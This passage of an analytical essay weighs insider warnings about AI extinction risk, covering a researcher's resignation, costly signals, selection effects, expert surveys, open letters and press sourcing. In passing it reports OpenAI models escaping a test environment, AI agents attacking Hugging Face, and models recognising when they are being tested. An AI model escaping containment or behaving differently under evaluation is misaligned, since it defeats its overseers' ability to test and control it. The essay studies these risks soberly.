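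Coxon wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of the race, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

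Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

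By 10 September Coxon's thread had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with two earlier resignations. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about a million people. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, about 4% of Coxon's total, although Leike had led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI and was better placed to judge the danger. Politicians also responded faster this time. Within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had described the risk as "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

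Lichtenberg attributes much of this to timing, since Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He also suggests that a cascade contributed, in which people come to believe a claim because they keep seeing it. Cascades spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the number of views is not evidence for or against what Coxon said.

### What an insider can see

An insider can testify to what unreleased systems do, how the company behaves, and what colleagues say in private. Listeners can judge this testimony like any other witness's, by asking whether the speaker was there and whether anyone else confirms it. They can't judge an insider's estimate of the probability of extinction this way, because no employee has observed that probability.

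The table sorts Coxon's main claims on this basis. They come from his thread and later interviews, as reported in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

| Coxon's claim | Could he have witnessed it? | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
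| Colleagues privately fear that AI could kill everyone | Yes | Hubinger, Marks and Benton backed him up |
| Anthropic staff call the next year or two "crunch time" | Yes | He says he is quoting them |
| Models know when someone is testing them | Yes | Researchers elsewhere can test this too |
| Anthropic plans to start having AI build its own successors as early as 2027 | Yes, if he saw the plans | Outsiders may be able to check later |
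| Superhuman systems that can "hack anything" are coming soon | No | A forecast, though he had seen recent progress up close |
| AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 | No | A forecast, and "could" makes it hard to prove wrong |
| No other human activity is as dangerous | No | Requires a comparison with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases |
| A temporary ban on improving models may be needed | No | A judgement about policy |

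Coxon could see what his colleagues did, but his accusation that neither company acts responsibly also depends on how great the danger is. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. That admission weakens the accusation but makes him more believable, since someone who only wanted to hurt the company would probably have left it out. But he had been at Anthropic for just four months, which is a short time to learn how a company behaves.

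His most famous claim is about what people believe, so it could be true even if AI never harms anyone. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argues that it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen unreleased models, while conceding that the warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". The argument is good when an insider says that the next model is much better at hacking. It is weaker for extinction, because neither Coxon nor Hubinger says that anything he has seen could cause it. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no such risk, and Hubinger said much the same. Their fear comes from an argument about future systems, and outsiders can examine that argument too.

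To judge an insider's warning, it helps to ask whether his estimate would be different if he had never seen an unreleased model. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, so he presumably hasn't seen what Anthropic was testing in 2026, but Lichtenberg reports that he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, which is similar to Hubinger's figure. Hubinger might have given a much lower figure without his job, but comparing the two estimates doesn't show that access made the difference.

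### What giving up shares proves

A costly signal is an act that is harder for an insincere person than for a sincere one, so it is evidence of sincerity. The economist Michael Spence used education as his example in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Even a degree that teaches nothing useful can help an employer identify able workers if less able people find it harder to earn.

The signal in Coxon's case was the equity he gave up. Anthropic's employees don't own any of their shares until they have stayed for six months, and he left two months short of that. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. The company went public on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), an AFP report, says that most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires. The size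 of his own grant isn't public.

An employee who quits and forfeits shares gives up the same amount of money whether or not she believes her own warning. Believing it doesn't make the shares worth much less to her either, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% still has a 90% chance of living to spend the money. But quitting gives a sincere employee a relief that an insincere one wouldn't feel, because she no longer has to help build something she thinks may kill everyone.

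Let *V* be the value of what somebody gives up by quitting, *F* the value of the attention and career opportunities that come from speaking out, and *C* what it is worth to a sincere person to have a clear conscience. An insincere person will quit only if *F* is greater than *V*, and a sincere one will quit if *F* + *C* is greater than *V*. Quitting therefore separates the two when

$$F < V < F + C$$

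If *F* is greater than *V*, both kinds of people would quit, so a resignation is not evidence of either. The relevant values are the ones the person expected before quitting. Coxon told AFP that he was "very surprised by everything" that followed, which suggests that he expected a small *F*. But Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting, so he must have expected some attention.

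Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his forecasts, sent a clearer signal when he left OpenAI in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. At the time, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, though he later said that the shares then made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI said that it would not take anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo therefore didn't lose his, but when he refused to sign, he had been willing to give them up to keep his freedom to speak.

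Neither man's sacrifice says much about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Suppose a listener thinks there is a probability *s* that a speaker is sincere. She would give his claim a probability *a* if she knew he was sincere and *b* if she knew he wasn't. Overall, she should give it

$$P(\text{claim}) = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a listener would give a warning a 15% chance of being true if she knew the speaker was sincere (*a*) and a 10% chance if she knew he wasn't (*b*). If she starts out 70% sure that he is sincere, her estimate is 13.5%. If his decision to forfeit shares makes her 95% sure, it rises to 14.75%. Even certainty about his sincerity can't take it above 15%. To go higher, she would need a reason to raise *a*, which depends on how well he can judge the question, and forfeiting shares is no evidence of that. In 1844, for example, some followers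 of the American preacher William Miller gave away their property because they sincerely but wrongly believed Christ would return that October.

Coxon also kept his OpenAI shares. On 9 November Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, asked him on stage whether this undermined his credibility. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, Coxon agreed that it was "blood money" and said, "I like money, bro." After much mockery he promised to give all the proceeds to AI safety organisations, which he had not named by 19 November. It isn't obvious that the shares made him less trustworthy. While he held them, he was arguing against his own financial interest if warnings like his hurt AI companies, but he stood to profit if such warnings are good publicity.

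### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics think warnings from people who have worked at AI companies are good publicity for those companies. On this view, talk of extinction raises the companies' valuations by making their products sound very powerful, and it invites regulation that established companies can afford but newcomers can't.

The newsletter Big Technology replied that the warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing. Politicians were using them to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies had to grow quickly to justify their valuations. The newsletter predicted that the episode could slow both companies' share offerings. Mowshowitz's point that the companies discourage such talk among their staff supports the newsletter's argument.

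The prediction about share offerings has since had a partial test, but the result is poor evidence for either side. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported the day after the resignation that Anthropic was aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. It listed about a month later than that, at $1.5 trillion. The delay and lower price could support Big Technology's view, though the critics could reply that the listing was still a record. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* mentions high borrowing costs and recent turmoil at Nvidia, either of which could have affected investors more than Coxon did.

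A company that mentions extinction in the prospectus for a share offering may be doing so mainly for legal reasons. Nolan notes that a prospectus has to disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones.

The marketing objection is much stronger against some speakers than others. An executive who owns shares and lobbies for a particular law has an obvious interest in how the public sees the danger. Coxon spent the day of Anthropic's listing outside its headquarters with protesters, saying that the company should refuse to let AI build more capable AI. A freeze would stop the leading companies from selling the systems that investors were paying for, so this demand is hard to explain as marketing on their behalf, even though a freeze might also keep them in the lead.

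Coxon could still have had a motive of his own. Big Technology rejects the marketing theory for the companies but says that speaking out is good marketing for whistleblowers, who can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Coxon had a Wikipedia article within a day. He talked about becoming an independent commentator or working for an auditing agency, and by November he was planning to join a nonprofit. Gizmodo observed that he had more choices than the week before. These opportunities are the *F* in the inequality above. They weaken the signal but don't cancel it, since few nonprofit jobs pay anything like what Anthropic's shares were worth.

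Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this quarrel overlooks a third possibility, that the warnings are sincere but mistaken. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they complain that everyone seems to assume the people raising the alarm are geniuses and asks only whether they are good or evil. They don't believe the safety community coordinated its response to Coxon. They think its members had been frustrated for months by the public's lack of interest and were ready to talk to any journalist who called.

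Narayanan and Kapoor also think the warnings are counterproductive because they draw attention away from dangers with better evidence. By their account, the agents' attacks over the summer got orders of magnitude less coverage than one man's resignation and predictions, even though the attacks had actually happened. Governments similarly neglect well-documented risks. Since 2009, at least 11 high-level panels have recommended ways to prepare for pandemics, and governments never carried out most of the recommendations.

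Evidence of sincerity can't rule out Narayanan and Kapoor's third possibility, that the warnings are an honest mistake, because people who are honestly mistaken are also sincere. But Narayanan and Kapoor can't show that the warnings are mistaken just by saying they could be. They need an argument about what advanced AI will do, and so do Coxon and Hubinger.

### Who joins, who leaves and who is free to talk

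Marks said that at AI companies, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The natural interpretation is that senior people know more and that what they know is frightening, but they may also have been frightened before they joined. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and its senior people are often its early employees. According to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026), many of its first employees believed that developing AI safely was the most important work they could do. At least 50 current and former employees have signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate 10% of their income, which comes from the same circles as effective altruism.

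Selection of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose that one AI researcher in five is seriously worried about extinction, and that worried researchers are four times as likely as others to join a particular company. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 4 by 4 gives even odds that a new employee is worried, so half the staff will be worried even if none of them has learned anything alarming at work. To find out whether the work itself changes minds, someone would have to ask the same people about their views before they joined and again a few years later.

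Public resignations add a second selection effect, because someone who leaves to start a company and thinks AI is perfectly safe has no reason to announce it. Mowshowitz quotes Robert O'Callahan, who worked on AI chips at Google, explaining that he left because his team's chips would make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Selection can also work the other way, since some of the people who worry most would never take a job at an AI company and so are not counted among its worried staff.

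In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to stop punishing people who criticise them over safety. Several signed anonymously. More recently, Jeffrey Ladish's nonprofit, Palisade Research, has published interviews with current and former AI company staff about existential risk. Mowshowitz says most such interviews are with former employees, because current ones face cultural pressure not to talk and sometimes can't get permission, especially at Anthropic.

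These interviews help explain why insiders worry, but they are a poor guide to how many do, because an organisation that is itself alarmed chose whom to approach, and most of the people who agreed to talk had left their companies. Current staff who stay silent may be more afraid than the public hears, or many of them may be fairly relaxed and prefer to get on with their work. Hubinger and Marks show that senior staff at Anthropic can be very blunt in public, at least after a colleague has spoken first.

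*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, has less of this problem because its signatories were employees of the leading companies. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, the letter asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatures and Nolan more than 1,300. The signatories included some of Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

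The letter shows that concern isn't confined to people who resign. But employees risk very little by signing something their boss has also signed, so each signature is a much weaker signal than Kokotajlo's refusal. The letter's request was also moderate, so an employee who put the chance of extinction at 1%, or who mainly feared more hacking incidents, could have signed without hesitation.

### The certainty trough

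An insider's confidence may depend on how close they are to the work. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the people who designed, used and criticised the guidance systems of American nuclear missiles. The missiles' opponents had the most doubts about their accuracy. The most confident people were committed to the missiles but not involved in producing the knowledge about their accuracy. The specialists who did produce it were less sure, because they knew how much judgement it involved. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty dips at a middle distance from the work.

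MacKenzie described confidence that a technology works. The nearest equivalent here is confidence in the methods meant to keep AI safe, and the pattern seems to fit. Marks, who works on such methods, says that researchers have only ways to "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have been more reassuring, arguing that more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend, most of the time.

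People one step removed from alignment research could be more certain of catastrophe than the researchers themselves. Hubinger works on alignment, and his estimate of "more than 10%" is compatible with thinking that humanity will very probably survive the decade. A campaigner who has learned the theory from books may be much surer of doom than he is. Coxon trained models but did not study how to control them, so he too is a step removed from research on control. Listeners who want to know how well safety methods work should therefore give more weight to Hubinger and Marks than to Coxon, though Coxon had the larger audience.

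People close to the work can still be overconfident about it. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that some climate modellers became so attached to their models that they were not the best judges of them, and that scientists who worked mainly with observations could be quicker to see the flaws. Safety researchers who have spent years on one theory of how AI will go wrong may have the same problem.

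Someone may also learn little from working with today's models about when a much more powerful one will arrive. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was just months away from runaway self-improvement. It did not happen within that time, although the engineer had presumably seen more of OpenAI's unreleased work than almost anyone who heard the warning.

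## Who counts as an expert when surveys, newsrooms and governments choose?

Reporters on deadline, committee clerks and survey teams with 20,000 names on their lists don't have time to look into each source's shareholdings and forecasting record. They need a quick rule for whom to ask, which might be anyone who has published at a big conference or just anyone who is available. The views on AI risk they find among experts depend a great deal on that rule and on the exact questions they ask.

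### Five surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the best-known surveys. It counts people as experts if they have recently published at one of the field's leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 such people, surveyed in October 2023. The results of the next round came out in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the 1,580 respondents had answered in December 2024, long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

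*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study, drew its sample more widely, from people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, looked for authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences who lived in the United States. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) selected people for their experience in AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after reading one another's reasons.

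| Survey | Who counted as an expert | When they answered | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from five conferences and a journal | October 2023 | Median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment |
| AI Impacts' next round, as reported by Portfolio | 1,580 authors from the same six venues | December 2024 | Median 10% for the same question |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | June and July 2024 | 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry |
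| Pew | 1,013 conference authors and presenters in the US | August to October 2024 | 56% expected AI to be good for the US over 20 years |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 people with experience in AI risk | Late 2025 | At least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 risks |

In the last row, Saeri and colleagues use "catastrophe" for an event that could mean a million deaths or financial losses of more than $100 billion, about as much damage as Hurricane Katrina did. That row sounds the most alarming, but someone could expect a disaster of that size from AI by 2030 and still think human extinction absurd.

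Even within one survey, the result depends on the mix of respondents. In Pew's sample, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to be good for the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies about three men for every woman. With equal numbers of men and women holding the same opinions, it would have been about 50%.

The difference was much bigger when the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a version of AI Impacts' extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% range before the event, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The wording and the date also differed, but people who chose to attend an event about existential risk were likely to be more worried than average.

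Choosing people by where they publish leaves out some obvious experts. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its latest sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it draws on. This may affect the results, since *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face complained that the 2023 survey ignored the main AI ethics conferences, where researchers discuss harms such as discrimination.

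Surveys can instead let people decide for themselves whether they qualify. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes a survey of 93 people that was open to anyone who claimed to work on AI safety or ethics. This meant it could include independent researchers and policy specialists who never publish, but it had no way to screen out people who overrate themselves.

Only one of these samples was surveyed after the summer of 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in the first nine days of October. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With so few respondents, chance alone could move any of these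 figures by up to nine points.

### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of three questions about extinction. The median answer was 5% for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It was 10% for the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, even though those cases are a subset of the first and so can't be more probable. No participant gave inconsistent answers, since each saw only one version. Perhaps naming a way for the disaster to happen made it easier to imagine. The third question covered only the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%.

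Forecasts of when machines will overtake people depend even more on the wording. Researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

The median doubled from 5% to 10% between the last two rounds, but few people need to have changed their minds to produce that rise. Respondents like round numbers, so the median can jump straight from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. Across the three questions, the share who did so went from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. The average for the first question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

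Organisers can also misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asked members what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report originally presented as a 23% probability. The institute restored the original wording after readers objected, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP*. Predicting what other experts will say is quite different from predicting what will happen with AI, particularly for someone who thinks the other experts are wrong.

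### The people who didn't answer

Survey teams tend to emphasize how large their surveys are. O'Donovan and colleagues think theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls that round the largest "conducted at the time", although the project's previous round had 2,778 respondents. A large sample can still be unrepresentative if the people who reply differ from those who don't. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. O'Donovan's team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the analysis were 4.3% of the 99,516 invited.

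Paul Christiano, who made the bet with Yudkowsky about the mathematics contest, tried to work out how much this could matter in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. About 40% of respondents had given a probability of at least 10% to extinction or something similarly bad. Suppose that worried researchers were *r* times as likely as the others to reply. If *s* is the worried share among respondents, the true share *q* is

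$$q = \frac{s}{s + r(1-s)}$$

With *s* at 40% and *r* at 3, *q* is 18%, which Christiano rounded to 20%. This would be a significant revision, as he thought, but a fifth of the field is still a lot of people. For the true share to be as low as 5%, worried researchers would have to be about 13 times as likely to reply, which is hard to believe. Grace and colleagues found that most groups replied at similar rates. This is only mildly reassuring, because they could compare only characteristics they already knew, which did not include nonrespondents' views on extinction.

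The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work, and she guessed that junior people were more likely to reply. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability people gave to an extremely bad outcome.

### Can 5% and 3% both be right?

In 2023, half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more. Less than a year later, O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and only 3% of their respondents named existential risk. They present this result as a corrective to what they see as AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term risks.

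The same people could have produced both results. A researcher who thinks that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is already filling the internet with misinformation would belong to the more worried half of AI Impacts' sample, but she might tell the London team that misinformation worries her most. If the two samples held the same opinions, at least 47% of researchers would give extinction a 5% chance or more but name something else as their greatest worry.

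The AI Impacts respondents did think this way. When Grace and colleagues showed them eleven troubling scenarios, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. In the 2024 round, Portfolio reports, the figure was 83%, compared with less than half for the scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals. In 2023, 55% of those who answered a separate question thought people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstanding AI research. A journalist could have used the same survey to report that AI researchers are frightened or that they think other people are confused.

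The imaginary researcher's ranking may not be reasonable. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which is hard to rank below misinformation. She might answer that the extinction question had no deadline, while misinformation is a current problem she can do something about. Or she may have made up the 5% on the spot and not thought about it since.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, suspects something like the last explanation. He told Scientific American that he read the 2023 survey and declined to take part because many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents to such surveys analyzed the risks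 carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction.

The objection about assumptions applies to only one of the four questions. Respondents had to assume such machines for a general question about good and bad outcomes, but not for the three direct questions about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that everyone who completed the survey answered the general question and one of the direct ones, and that the medians were similar. But this doesn't answer Dietterich's other point. Similar numbers from four questions show that the result isn't an accident of one wording, but they don't show how long anyone thought before answering.

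Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments *against* expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' views vary more than people think. The London team also has a point of view, and in its paper it advises policymakers to work on the risks the public already worries about "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Each team asked the question it considered important, and the questions were bound to favour different answers.

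The London figure is also low partly because the team split related fears into small categories. It read 3,718 written answers and put each into up to three of 51 categories. "Existential risk" received 3.4%, but there were separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears that AI is unsafe (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these five come to 12%, or less if some answers fell into more than one. The largest single category, malicious use, had 10.6%. Combining all five would favor the safety side, though, and someone could equally combine malicious use with ordinary misuse.

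O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading too much into their results. They expect that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply, and that respondents understood the terms in different ways. The survey was available only in English, and more than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Their broader conclusion is that opinion among AI researchers is far more varied than public debate suggests. This is probably right, and it doesn't depend on the exact percentage. For instance, 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed.

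### Counting signatures

Surveys at least record how many people received an invitation. An open letter lists the people who agreed with its text but not those who read it and declined to sign.

The most quoted example is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The security expert Bruce Schneier also signed, and was surprised by the headlines about experts warning of extinction. Two days after publication, he wrote on his blog that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had understood the sentence to mean that AI was comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, and so worth taking seriously without panicking.

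Schneier's reading is a little strained, since the sentence does mention the risk of extinction, but he was probably not the only signatory who endorsed the general idea more than the wording. In 2023 two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, contacted the first hundred signatories of an earlier Future of Life Institute letter, which had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Relatively few of those who answered thought that AI was about to threaten humanity. Others had signed because they were concerned about the speed of commercial competition or wanted to start a debate. Because people can sign a short text for different reasons, it attracts more signatures than a detailed one, but each signature is weaker evidence of what the signer believes.

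In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Other signatories included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the musician will.i.am, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement had more than 800 signatures when it came out and later passed 100,000.

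The second condition for lifting the ban is public support, and on that will.i.am has as much standing as a professor, though it would be silly to treat him as an expert on whether superintelligence is controllable. Support from Bannon and Rice also shows that the demand crosses party lines. The first condition, scientific consensus, is harder to apply because someone would have to decide whose agreement counts, and the surveys show how much the answer depends on that choice.

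Bannon's and Rice's signatures might add almost nothing to Hinton's as evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Neither Bannon nor Rice has studied neural networks, and both may have learned about the danger from the same few scientists. Their agreement looks like strong evidence because they disagree about nearly everything else, and they probably did reach their political judgements separately.

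A formula that statisticians use for correlated data gives an idea of how quickly such signatures lose value. Suppose *n* people each estimate some quantity, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*. The average of their estimates is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If *ρ* is 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, 350 people count as about 10 independent ones, and so do 100,000 people. More signatures of the same kind cannot raise the total above 1/*ρ*, here 10. Adding one person who learned about the subject in a completely different way would help more than adding thousands more who learned about it the same way.

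*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) is an extreme case. Kauk put AI Impacts' extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers, but warns that their answers aren't independent judgements, because the models probably learned from published polls of experts, among other things. Agreement among the models could therefore reflect little more than the surveys by Grace's team.

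### Whom reporters call

Companies have long had an advantage in AI news. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 Oxford study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, analysed 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of that year. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives, and about 12% mentioned Elon Musk. Reporters mostly followed events, and companies create many more events than professors do. The study predates ChatGPT, so the proportions may have changed, but product launches still generate a lot of AI news.

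After Coxon resigned in September 2026, reporters had to find people to discuss it. For Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, the reporter quoted two people who were worried and two who were sceptical. The worried pair were hardly independent of each other, since Nate Soares runs MIRI and Thomas Larsen used to work there. The sceptics were better chosen. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute is a former safety engineer at OpenAI. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University was asked whether AI could make a virus that wipes out humanity. He has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, and few people have credentials that fit the question so well. He explained why it is much harder to make a working virus than to design one, though that doesn't rule out other kinds of disaster.

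Readers also depend on the labels that journalists attach to sources. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Calling Christiano a pioneer is fair, because he helped develop a widely used method of training models on human feedback. But readers who don't know of him may imagine someone who invented neural networks, and a phrase like "alignment researcher" would have better helped them judge which of his opinions to trust.

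Survey results also change when the news reports them. The headline of Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the middle of a very wide range of answers as researchers' shared view, and dropped the part of the question about disempowerment. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* understated the concern of the experts in the Delphi study. It reported that they had given AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, but they gave at least 10% to each of 18 separate risks, and 21.5% to the one they rated most likely, AI with dangerous capabilities. Since the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of one particular kind, the panel's overall figure must be at least 21.5%.

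Some journalists avoid choosing individual voices. Bloomberg's journalists, in an article that appears in Greek as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, called the Forecasting Research Institute's polling the best attempt they knew of to predict AI's effects. An advantage of this polling is that somebody checks the panel's forecasts against events, but a journalist still has to choose which group's forecasts to report. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave AI an even chance of reliably completing eight-hour software tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the public by 2037.

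Other outlets used the survey figures to put striking interviews in perspective. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on Palisade Research's interviews, quotes Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, comparing humanity's chances to a coin toss. Two paragraphs then warn that the interviewees aren't representative and give the AI Impacts median of 10%, so readers can see how unusual Irving's estimate is.

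### Whom legislators invite

Nobody has to qualify as an expert to testify before the US Congress. The party with a majority on a committee chooses most of the witnesses, and the minority usually gets to add one. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, used records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. It found that partisan considerations affected how much committees relied on outsiders and which outsiders they asked. But House rules require witnesses from outside government to submit a CV and disclose relevant government funding, so members can check their backgrounds.

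Three hearings in 2025 show how much depends on the subject the committee has chosen. The four witnesses at the Senate Commerce Committee's May hearing on winning the AI race were Sam Altman of OpenAI and executives from Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the data centre company CoreWeave. All of them knew a great deal about what it takes to build AI, and their companies stood to gain if America built more of it. Altman told the senators that it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies released powerful models. Two years earlier, he had suggested to another Senate committee that the government should license such models. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, but it would have helped to hear from a witness with no financial stake in the answer.

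In June, a House committee on competition with China heard from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, a defence scholar, and the head of a group that lobbies on AI risk. The panel was more varied, though the committee had already framed the subject as why American AI must lead. In September, a Senate subcommittee on crime invited parents who said chatbots had harmed their children, including the father of a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The parents had no technical credentials and didn't need any, because, like the Cumbrian farmers, they could describe something the engineers had not seen. A psychologist and a specialist in children's media also testified, and could say whether the parents' experiences were part of a pattern.

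Legislators also learn a lot in private, with no opposing witness and no published transcript. The representatives who, by Soares's account, joined his meeting in Washington in September 2026 heard from a man who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome. Unless they also met someone like Xing, they could not know how his answer would stand up to a good objection. The same is true when a company's lobbyists visit, which happens far more often.

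### How official panels choose

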